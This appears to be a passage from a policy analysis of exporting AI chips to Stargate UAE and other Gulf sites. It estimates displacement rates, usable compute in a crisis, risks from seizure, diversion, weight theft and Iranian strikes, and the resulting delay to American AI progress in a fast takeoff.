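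The difficulty is getting enough power to a particular site on time, more than generating enough nationally. The United States uses about 450 GW on average, so building the 5 GW planned for Abu Dhabi there instead would add about 1%. Amazon has 44 GW of data center capacity in development in sixteen states, against 13.9 GW in operation. Plumbers and electricians are so scarce in West Texas that Amazon is paying to house construction workers for two or three years. It also keeps an internal dashboard of power at risk from transmission bottlenecks, grid operators' demands to cut consumption, and contracts under which Amazon loses its grid allocation if a project misses a deadline. In 2023 the executive in charge promised that Amazon's cloud business would end its capacity shortage by 2027, but the business now expects demand to exceed capacity that year too.

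Power could become a tighter limit than chip supply before Stargate UAE is complete. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). If grid connections grow more slowly than shipments, more chips will end up in warehouses and d will fall.

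Chips can also sit idle in Abu Dhabi. A shipment that reaches an unfinished Stargate building adds nothing to E. If an American site could have used those chips at once, the formula understates the loss, and an analyst should add the idle chips to the exported total.

### The fall in rents in late 2026

All of this evidence predates November 2026, when the price of renting AI chips dropped. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to a summary by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Other measures show a smaller drop. The head of the AI company Featherless AI signed three- to five-year leases at 20% below October's average. SemiAnalysis found that contract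 rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

In a real glut, extra chips at home would stand idle, and d would be low. So it matters which chips have become cheaper, and for whom.

Rental prices in the wider market don't follow a chip's age, which counts against the explanation that old chips are in surplus while new ones remain scarce. One case does fit that explanation. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a model from before Nvidia's Blackwell generation. SpaceX, which owns them, is offering them to other customers at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the going rate, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. But in an index of actual deals that Parekh cites, the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, while the older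 H200 had fallen 16% since early November. Rents for the H100, which is older still, had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Some analysts attribute that rise to tight credit, which would make sense if companies that can't finance new chips are renting old ones.

Cluster size explains the prices better. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, which is roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying for large ones. Small customers had been paying a scarcity premium, which has disappeared. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents for large clusters with fast networks are still climbing steeply and that the decline is mainly in clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out large clusters. But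 SpaceX is also trying to rent GB300s from others to run its Grok model, so that it can devote its own Colossus 2 site to training, and it will accept only chips that are already powered and online. It is seeking these chips even as it builds up to 3 GW of its own capacity, which suggests that large developers are still short of chips.

The kind of customer also matters. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading labs and largest cloud companies tied up nearly all new chips for most of 2026 in contracts of up to five years, leaving little for anyone else to rent. The companies now trying to get out of leases are smaller. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers.

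The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 100,000 GB300s, twenty times Musk's threshold for a small cluster. Chips are still scarce for clusters that large, so the November price drop is only weak evidence for a low d.

One cause of the drop in rents is close to a natural experiment on d. The export rule of November 2026 forced cloud companies to stop serving some foreign customers, and SemiAnalysis estimates that this left about 300 MW of compute in need of new tenants, one and a half times the first stage of Stargate UAE. If American developers take it within a few months, d is high, whereas d is low if much of it stays empty. The fall in rents doesn't by itself show that d is low, because a chip that an American startup rents at a discount is still being used by an American developer, though the work may be worth less. SemiAnalysis sees the lower prices as a sign that a market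 frozen for most of the year is functioning again. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027, which they could hardly have done in the spring.

### What Gulf money adds

The UAE has promised to match the data centers it builds at home with investment in American ones. According to Mowshowitz, a majority of its data center money has to go to the United States. At best, this matching could cancel the loss. If the UAE spent $38 billion on a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi and the same on a gigawatt in Ohio, the compute added in the United States would equal the compute exported, and d could not exceed 0. But this requires that nobody else would have paid for the Ohio site, and that its chips would not have gone to another American site. While chips are scarce, most of them would have gone to another American site anyway. Emirati money would do more good in American power plants and transmission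 lines, provided that chips are available to use the power.

Headline investment figures are poor evidence of what will be built. The UAE said in 2025 that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about 37 times its existing direct investment there, which Mowshowitz put at $38 billion, and nearly three-quarters of its wealth funds' assets. Mowshowitz treated the pledge as an aspiration and would have counted $200 billion of investment as a success. The deals announced during Trump's visit, worth $200 billion, included aircraft, oil and aluminum.

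Actual projects were far smaller when the agreement was made public. G42's cloud business, Core42, was running a 10 MW data center in Fort Worth, Texas, and had a 70 MW campus in upstate New York that might pass 200 MW in 2026, according to Patel and colleagues. At $38 million per megawatt, those 80 MW come to about $3 billion, or 0.2% of the pledge. Both projects also predate the agreement, so they can't be credited to it. The Saudi data center company DataVolt promised $20 billion for American sites, enough for a little over 500 MW at the same cost. To count any of this against d, an analyst would need to identify finished sites and show that no other investor would have paid for them.

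Mowshowitz's confidence in the funds of American technology companies now looks weaker than the claim about a fixed pool of chips. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, had turned negative by July 2026, at −$7.6 billion on a rolling basis, and its executives expect it to stay negative for the next few years. Wallstreetcn reported that in October the company was trying to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. Cailian Press lists higher financing costs among the reasons demand for Nvidia's chips has cooled. If credit keeps tightening, American buyers may cancel orders. Patel and colleagues would then have been right about money, but a year or two early, and Gulf purchases would be keeping production up instead of taking chips from other buyers.

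### The next buyer

A chip that isn't sold to the UAE won't necessarily stay in the United States, which has also been licensing sales to China. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that it was making previously confidential license records public. According to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026), BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that the sellers had applied for in the six months from December 2025. The approved number is about 1.8 times the UAE's yearly quota. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) notes that some of the customers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to China's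 military.

It is less clear how many chips China has received. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records list the licenses as "Approved, not shipped". China would probably not get the same chips as Abu Dhabi, since Chiam and colleagues mention Nvidia preparing H200s, not GB300s, for Chinese customers. But both models need high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes their logic dies with closely related processes. If the Gulf bought fewer GB300s, some of the memory and factory time could go to chips for China.

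This strengthens the case for exports to the Gulf in two ways. It lowers d, because American developers would not have had those chips. It also makes the alternative worse for the United States than leaving the chips unused, since a rival would be using them. Neither reason applies if Washington stops licensing sales to China or gives domestic buyers priority.

Most of the queue for chips is probably still American. The five largest American owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute, and the leading labs tied up most new chips in 2026. If the 80–20 split in the UAE's quota also applies to Stargate UAE, American companies would run four-fifths of its chips and G42 would have the rest. Without the deal, the American companies would presumably have wanted their compute elsewhere, and about 70% of G42's chips might have gone to American buyers, in line with present ownership. American buyers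 would then have received 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.94, of the chips. If all of G42's chips had gone to China or other foreign buyers instead, the American share would have been 0.8.

### Estimates for Stargate UAE

The estimates below are for the full gigawatt in January 2028. The inputs are judgments, but writing them down shows which ones matter.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips that would have existed anyway | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
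| Share of those that American developers would have got | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Share of those that they could have run | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Compute added at home by Gulf money | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Displacement rate (d), rounded | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Loss as a share of American-owned compute, with no access in a crisis | 0.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The high estimate assumes the world that Mowshowitz and Schneider described, in which TSMC and the memory makers remain sold out, American sites have power for whatever chips they can get, and Gulf investment in the United States replaces money that others would have spent.

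In the middle estimate, chips are still the main shortage, but two years of Gulf orders have led to some extra production. A fifth of the displaced chips would otherwise have been waiting for electricity, as some of Amazon's are now. For the gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, Gulf money adds 50 MW in the United States. That is less than the New York campus alone, but it counts only capacity that nobody else would have built.

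The low estimate assumes that power overtakes chips as the main limit, so American developers could have run only 40% of the chips they would have received. It also assumes that credit stays tight, so Gulf orders keep some factories busy and Gulf investors rescue about 150 MW of American projects. Even then, d is slightly above zero. It would turn negative if Gulf money added more than about 260 MW in the United States.

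d depends most on the share of the chips that American developers could have run. Lowering that share from 0.8 to 0.4, with the other inputs at their middle values, reduces d from 0.6 to about 0.3. The evidence for a chip shortage comes from TSMC's production lines, memory suppliers and Nvidia's order book, whereas much of the evidence for a power shortage comes from one company. A d above 0.6 is therefore easier to defend at present than one below 0.3.

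For the narrower comparison with the five leading developers, d should be somewhat lower, because some of the displaced compute would have gone to other American companies. If d is 0.5, the loss would be 2.6% of the compute those five are likely to be using in January 2028.

Several developments would justify changing these numbers:

- Rents for large clusters start to fall as well. If they kept falling for two or three quarters, leading labs would no longer be short of chips, and the middle estimate should move toward the low one.
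- Amazon's stored racks go into service. That would raise d, while similar reports from Microsoft, Google or Meta would lower it.
- The 300 MW that the November rule released finds tenants. American labs signing for most of it by the spring of 2027 would be good evidence for a d above 0.6.
- Nvidia stops describing itself as short of supply, or its customers begin to cancel orders. Gulf purchases would then displace few American ones.
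- Emirati investors finish an American power plant or data center that had failed to find other backers. One such site of a few hundred megawatts would matter more to d than the rest of the $1.4 trillion pledge.
- Customs or company records show large deliveries to China under the existing licenses. The next buyer for G42's share would then look less likely to be American.

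## Establishing who could use the exported chips in a crisis

If American developers lost all access to Stargate UAE, the United States would lose about 1.3% of American-owned compute in January 2028, assuming the middle displacement rate of 0.6. But OpenAI is supposed to be using the site, so *a*, the share American developers could use in a crisis, could be well above zero and the loss much smaller. A crisis here means a period of months when compute matters far more than usual, such as the start of a fast takeoff or a confrontation with China.

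### Owners, operators, tenants and hosts

Four parties have some control over an exported chip. The owner can sell it or decline to renew a lease. The operator runs the machines and holds the administrator passwords, so in practice it decides what the chip works on. The tenant has a contract for computing time, which protects the tenant only as far as courts will enforce it. The host state controls the electricity, the border and the police, and can overrule the other three.

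Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. G42 is building the site "for OpenAI", according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release. When the partners announced the project in May 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The host and probable owner are therefore Emirati, while the operators and the main tenant are American. However, the reported export agreements may let Oracle buy some or all of the chips. If Oracle owned all of them, only the territory would be foreign.

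American cloud companies can already redirect computing capacity at the sites they own and run. Amazon or Microsoft, for example, can shift its own capacity from a retailer to an AI developer without asking anyone in Abu Dhabi, as long as its contracts with the retailer allow it. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that the first approvals under the UAE agreement, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle. At the time, G42 was still arguing that it could safely own and house such chips itself.

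Humain's sites are harder to classify. The Saudi state owns the company and the sites are in Saudi Arabia, but some tenants are American. One is xAI, with its planned 500 MW center. Another is the unnamed customer due to get 50 of the 84 MW in the October 2026 plan. It is unclear who will hold the administrator passwords in either case.

### How inference abroad can free chips at home

A cluster in Abu Dhabi can help American developers train a model without doing any of the training itself. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips in Texas, half serving customers and half training, and rents another 100 in Abu Dhabi. In a crisis, the developer moves 100 chips' worth of customer traffic to Abu Dhabi, which frees 100 chips in Texas for training. All the exported chips are therefore usable, and a is 1.

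Distance is a smaller obstacle to serving American customers from the Gulf than it may seem. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) puts the round trip for a signal to South Asia at 25–40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150–200 from the US East Coast. Soliman uses these figures to argue that the Gulf is a good place from which to serve Mumbai, but the longer one also suggests that American customers would face a delay of perhaps a fifth of a second if their traffic moved to Abu Dhabi. Few people would notice that delay in an answer that takes ten seconds to write, and even fewer in an agent's task that takes all afternoon.

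Some training work can move as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts is a kind of inference and often uses most of the compute. The resulting files are small enough to send over ordinary network links, so the chips that update the weights can stay in Texas, but the developer has to keep sending its newest weights to Abu Dhabi.

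There are several ways for this to go wrong:

- **Data rules.** Many governments and hospitals require their data to stay in a particular country, so their work can't move to the Gulf. After Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in March 2026, Amazon advised customers to move their work out of the region. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* asks whether the law is flexible enough for critical services to migrate like that. The same problem arises when a developer wants to send work in the other direction.
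- **Local contracts.** Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors, as Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported. If such customers fill 40 of the 100 chips and OpenAI has to keep serving them, a falls to 0.6. Gulf funds are also discussing a part in a $20–30 billion financing round, so some of these customers may be hard to disappoint.
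- **A developer that keeps its best model at home.** If OpenAI were willing to run only last year's model in Abu Dhabi, it could move only the traffic that last year's model can handle. If that filled 30 of the 100 chips, a would be 0.3.

For these reasons, ordinary use is a poor guide to a. A chip that answers questions for an Emirati ministry earns OpenAI money, but it doesn't free up any computing capacity in Texas.

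### Who may receive chips under the July 2026 rule

American law also limits who can use the chips. Under the rule of July 10, 2026, advanced chips sent to the UAE or transferred within it still need a license by default, although the rule is often described as giving the UAE license-free access. According to the Federal Register, BIS enforces this requirement unless "the ultimate consignee and all end users" have approval, so one unapproved end user is enough to trigger it. (The ultimate consignee is the party that finally receives the shipment.)

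| Recipient | Treatment since July 10, 2026 |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No license for advanced chips; easier access to many military and other sensitive goods. State-owned companies, contractors and grantees don't share this approval |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | No license for advanced chips until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license for advanced chips; the same easier access to other goods as the government |
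| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company focused on AI | License required, with a promise of favorable review |
| Everyone else in the UAE | License required |

G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list, so Stargate UAE can operate as planned. Anthropic is not, which could matter if Washington wanted it to take over capacity there in an emergency. The rule takes its definition of an end user from elsewhere in the export regulations, and that definition may not cover a company that rents chips remotely. Even if it does, the Commerce Secretary must decide on a request for approval within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and could presumably do so in a day. Because Washington can lift the restriction whenever it likes, the restriction hardly lowers *a*.

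G42 and Core42 have to become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply for a new approval. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets this as requiring them to have US headquarters. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* summarizes Bloomberg reporting that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option is a new US-based company. The executives had made no final decision.

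American ownership would help a little. A court in New York could order the parent company to honor OpenAI's contract, and the US government has emergency powers over American firms that it lacks over Emirati ones. But the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, within reach of the local police. If G42 instead missed the deadline and got no new approval, it could no longer receive chips without a license, but the rule doesn't require anyone to return or switch off chips that have already arrived.

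BIS "intends to favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to MGX, but the law firm Steptoe notes that this doesn't make MGX an approved entity. BIS could therefore still make a license conditional on American developers getting priority in an emergency. The rule attaches no such condition to G42's approval and sets no limit on the number of chips. Approved companies are still subject to the separate license requirements for dangerous uses and blacklisted users.

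### Seizure by the host state

In his 2024 memo, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the clusters companies were planning might be used to train and run superhuman AI, so America should build them at home or in close democratic allies. He warned that if the race became intense, a Gulf ruler could take over the data centers and use them to build superhuman AI. Even an unspoken threat to do so, he argued, would give the ruler influence over American AI. He compared this to America's dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s.

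Supporters of control also cite the Suez case, in which Egypt nationalized the company that ran the canal. The British government and French investors owned most of the company. Britain and France invaded with Israel, then withdrew under American pressure. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

The oil embargo of 1973 is a closer parallel. When Saudi Arabia banned oil shipments to the United States that October, American companies still owned three-quarters of Aramco, which pumped the kingdom's oil, and Aramco carried out the ban. Abu Dhabi was among the first to announce its own embargo. So *a* should be below 1 even for sites that an American company owns and operates.

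Both parallels have limits. A canal or an oil field can produce for decades with modest help from abroad, while AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. A seized cluster would also need spare parts and software support from American companies. OpenAI could probably delete its models remotely, leaving the host to rely on open models. The UAE would lose its supply of newer chips, risk having Washington freeze its American assets, and fall out with its main military partner while Iran remained a threat. Nationalization also didn't always end access. Saudi Arabia bought out Aramco's American owners in stages by 1980, and they went on buying its oil.

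The deterrents against seizing a cluster are strongest in a slow takeoff, when losing five future generations of chips would far outweigh the gain from one cluster. In a fast takeoff, a ruler might decide that one cluster in the right year is worth more than all the chips that come later. The threat of withholding future chips is therefore weakest when American developers most need the compute.

Still, seizing Stargate UAE to win the race would make little sense, because even the full gigawatt would equal only 2.2% of American-owned compute. The UAE seems more likely to use its position to bargain. It could ask for a larger share of the capacity, a higher price or access to a restricted model, and delay permits until it got an answer. American developers would keep some of the compute but pay more for it.

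### Diversion and counting racks

Diversion adds less to net compute loss than its prominence in public debate suggests. If a Chinese company secretly used 5% of a site's chips, American developers would lose at most 5% of the site's compute. The greater harm is that a rival gains compute, which the formula for net compute loss leaves out, so an analyst has to count it separately.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the worry in 2025. He argued that advanced chips come in server racks eight feet tall that weigh about two tons, so nobody can carry one off in a briefcase, and an inspector can visit the data center and count them.

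Sacks is mostly right about physical theft from a large, known site. The 100,000 GB300s in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would fill about 1,400 racks, at 72 chips to a rack, and a small team could count those in a day. But a count would not show who was using the chips, since a barred company could rent time on them over the internet. It would also miss chips that disappeared before they reached the site. Counting also gets harder as the number of sites grows, as it likely will if the UAE disperses its later data centers.

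American officials have asked for more than a count of server racks. TNW reports that Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. G42 also says its controls include personnel screening, access limits, continuous logging and keeping regulated equipment separate. These are the right kind of measures against remote misuse, though the list comes from the company itself.

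US officials also have to be willing to act on what the logs show. At the same hearing, Democrats pointed out that a company linked to G42's chairman had bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency venture months before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the implied connection, and there has been no finding of improper conduct. G42 has a strong incentive to behave well for now because its approval expires in April, but permanent access would weaken that incentive.

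### Theft of model weights

To serve customers from data centers in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put a full copy of the model's weights there. Anyone who copied the weights would have the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. This worry predates the Gulf agreements. ThePrint reported that China hawks in Congress scrutinized Microsoft's 2024 plan to supply G42 with chips and model weights.

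Stealing model weights doesn't stop the chips from working, so theft affects a only through what developers are willing to send. Thieves can also steal weights from Texas by hacking the network or recruiting an employee, but in Abu Dhabi there is the added risk of a host government with physical access to the machines and its own intelligence service.

There are technical defenses against that too. Newer Nvidia chips can keep weights encrypted except inside the processor module, and an operator can limit how fast data leaves the building, so that copying a very large file is slow and sets off an alarm. But academic researchers have broken this kind of hardware protection by attaching equipment to servers they possessed, and a host state could do the same.

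A cautious developer might therefore keep its newest, unreleased models at home and send only those it already sells. This would rule out using the Gulf for reinforcement learning on the newest model. It would affect the plan to move customer traffic there much less, because customers mostly use released models. That plan fails only if the developer considers even its released models too valuable to expose.

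### War

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and another drone damaged an AWS data center in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage. RUSI describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

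The damage was lasting. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The damage there spanned several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

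Most AWS customers resumed operations in other regions, which shows how a war could worsen the compute shortage. Customers who leave a damaged site need chips elsewhere, so American developers could lose the Gulf capacity and then face more competition for capacity at home.

American ownership, which offers some protection against the host state, made these sites more attractive targets for Iran. The Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included facilities of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack.

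Soliman replies that Gulf air defenses performed well. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones hit something. That is an interception rate of around 95%, and Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is feasible. But 403 weapons got through, and a data center is a large, fixed target that an attacker can disable by hitting its power or cooling. The interception rate may also be lower for a site that Iran has singled out, especially one next to an air base.

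The war hasn't stopped construction. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect staff at the height of the fighting. Soliman found that some American cloud companies were waiting to see how the war would end, though industry sources expected projects to pick up again quickly once the outlook was clearer.

The Straits Times reported that, besides dispersing the later data centers, Emirati officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, backup cooling, drone and missile interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Reuters could not determine how the redesign would affect costs or schedules. Dispersal would limit the damage from any one attack. It would do little harm to inference, which runs well on many separate clusters, but would make the compute less useful for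 a single large training run.

### A range for each kind of ownership

The average usable share, a, can be estimated by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of the compute that American developers could use if the host cooperated and nobody attacked the site. The second is the chance that they would not lose access through seizure, a cutoff or war. Both numbers are judgments, informed mainly by the AWS losses and the oil embargo.

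| Ownership and use | Usable if the host cooperates | Chance that access survives | Usable share (a), rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company owns and operates the chips | 0.8–0.95 | 0.75–0.9 | 0.6–0.85 |
| A Gulf company owns the chips and an American developer uses them, as planned at Stargate UAE | 0.5–0.85 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.35–0.75 |
| A Gulf company owns the chips and uses them itself or rents them to local customers | 0–0.2 | 0.7–0.9 | 0–0.2 |

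American-owned sites lose a little capacity to local customers who can't be moved. The low figure for Stargate UAE is based on the assumption that Emirati customers and caution about sending models there make half the site unavailable. The bottom row is slightly above zero because the UAE or Saudi Arabia might lend some capacity as a favor or in exchange for something. At the low end, American-owned sites get a somewhat better chance of keeping access because the host can interfere more easily through a local owner. The advantage is small because American-owned sites are more exposed to Iran.

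Humain's sites need to be split by tenant. In the October 2026 plan, the American customer's 50 MW belong in the second row and the other 34 MW in the third. If the displacement rate is the same for both parts, *a* is about 0.2–0.5 for the whole project.

With d still at 0.6, a range of 0.35–0.75 reduces the net compute loss for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE in January 2028 from 1.3% of American-owned compute to 0.3–0.9%. The contract between G42 and OpenAI would narrow that range more than any other evidence, especially if it showed how much capacity OpenAI must reserve for Emirati customers.

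An average also doesn't show how much the losses would vary from one crisis to another. In most crises OpenAI would probably keep the use of at least half the site, but in a few it would lose all of it at once. A war could disable nearby American-owned sites at the same time. Anyone deciding how much to rely on the Gulf should also run the formula with *a* = 0.

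## Estimating the cost if AI progress is about to accelerate sharply

The middle estimate is that exporting the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would leave American developers about 0.6% short of compute in January 2028 and delay them by about two days. If they lost all access to the site and would otherwise have used nearly all its chips, the shortfall would be 2% and the delay about a week. Few people would notice a week's delay in an ordinary year, but in a fast takeoff AI might improve as much in a week as it now does in two months.

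### The net compute loss

In the section on counting compute, E is 253,000 H100-equivalents and W is 37 million for the first 200 MW at the end of 2026. For the full gigawatt in January 2028, E is 2.02 million and W is 92 million. The section on where the chips would have gone gives displacement rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the section on access in a crisis gives a usable share between 0.35 and 0.75. The middle case uses a displacement rate of 0.6 and a usable share of 0.55, the midpoint of the range. For the full gigawatt, s is then 2.02 million × 0.6 × (1 − 0.55) / 92 million, or 0.6%.

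| Case | d | *a* | s at 200 MW, end of 2026 | s at 1 GW, January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| High, with no access | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The low and high cases each use extreme values for both *d* and *a*, so the true figure is probably well inside that range. The bottom row covers a crisis in which the UAE closes the site or Iran destroys it.

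If d is 0.5 and we measure against the narrower total of 39 million H100-equivalents for the five leading developers, the loss from the full gigawatt is 1.2%, or 2.6% with no access.

### Turning lost compute into lost time

Two formulas convert s into a delay. One is for when compute keeps growing, and the other is for a takeoff so short that developers have to rely on the chips they already have.

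Suppose first that American compute grows by a factor g each year. A developer that loses a share s has 1 − s times the compute it would have had. It reaches its original level after D more years, when growth has made up the loss:

(1 − s) × g^D = 1

Solving for D gives the delay in years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

D = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

If g is 2.5, the growth rate used in the estimates of W, a 1% loss amounts to 4 days, a 5% loss to 20 days, and a 10% loss to 42 days.

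This formula assumes that progress depends on reaching a given amount of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, similarly assume that AI capabilities grow in proportion to the growth rate of compute. They study a lasting slowdown in that growth, which sets developers back more than a single loss of compute. If repeated exports cut American growth from 2.5-fold to 2.45-fold a year, developers would be about 25 days behind after three years, and the delay would keep growing.

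The formula also leaves out better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued regardless of how many chips developers had, a 1% loss would delay progress by less than two days instead of four. But finding better algorithms takes compute too, so the delay would shrink by less than that.

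Now suppose that a takeoff would last T years with full compute, and that no new chips arrive in that time. Let research speed vary as compute to the power α (the Greek letter alpha, unrelated to the usable share *a*). If α is 1, a 10% loss of compute slows research by 10%. If α is 0.5, it slows research by about 5%. Losing a share s cuts research speed to (1 − s)^α of what it would have been, so the same research takes T / (1 − s)^α years. The extra time is:

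T × ((1 − s)^(−α) − 1)

A 5% loss adds about 9 days to a one-year takeoff if α is 0.5, and 19 days if α is 1. The formula holds even when AI speeds up its own development, provided the loss slows every stage by the same percentage, because the whole schedule then stretches by that percentage.

In reality, some new chips would arrive during the year. If compute still grew 2.5-fold and the lost chips stayed at 5% of the total, the delay at α = 1 would be about 12 days. Much of the research would happen late in the year, when developers would have more chips and could catch up faster.

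For the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, the delays are:

| Case | s | Compute growing 2.5-fold a year | One-year takeoff, α = 0.5 | One-year takeoff, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05% | 5 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Middle | 0.6% | 2.4 days | 1.1 days | 2.2 days |
| High | 1.3% | 5.1 days | 2.4 days | 4.8 days |
| High, with no access | 2.0% | 7.9 days | 3.7 days | 7.4 days |

The first 200 MW would cause a delay of less than a day in the middle case and two and a half days at most. The high estimate for the UAE and Saudi Arabia together was 4.4% of American-owned compute, which would mean a delay of 16 days while compute was growing, with d at 0.9 and no access. A delay of a month would require a loss of about 7%, more than three times the loss from all of Stargate UAE even if every chip there came from an American developer and none stayed usable.

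### How strongly research speed depends on compute

Moving α from 0.5 to 1 doubles the delay in a takeoff. Research budgets offer one way to estimate α. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, 1% more of an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. If chips added more per dollar than researchers did, the company would buy chips instead of hiring until the two were equal. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves about two-thirds for compute and some smaller items.

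That would put α at about 0.67 if doubling research effort doubled the speed of progress. But people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the effort raised speed by only 60%, α would be a little under 0.5.

α should rise once AI does the research, because AI researchers run on chips. A developer that loses 1% of its chips then loses 1% of both its researchers and its experiments, so its research effort falls by 1% whether researchers or experiments were in shorter supply. If no work were duplicated, α would be 1.

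Most of the published debate is about a different question, whether AI research could accelerate sharply with no new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that it could. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms yield more and better AI researchers, and progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware. The main objection is that testing ideas takes compute.

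In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff. A large enough supply of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if this elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

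Their result depends on whether they count raw compute or large experiments. With raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58, easily high enough for an explosion to be plausible. But training runs were growing quickly too, and researchers may need large experiments to learn what works in large models. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier-size experiments each lab could run, the elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero. In that case, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

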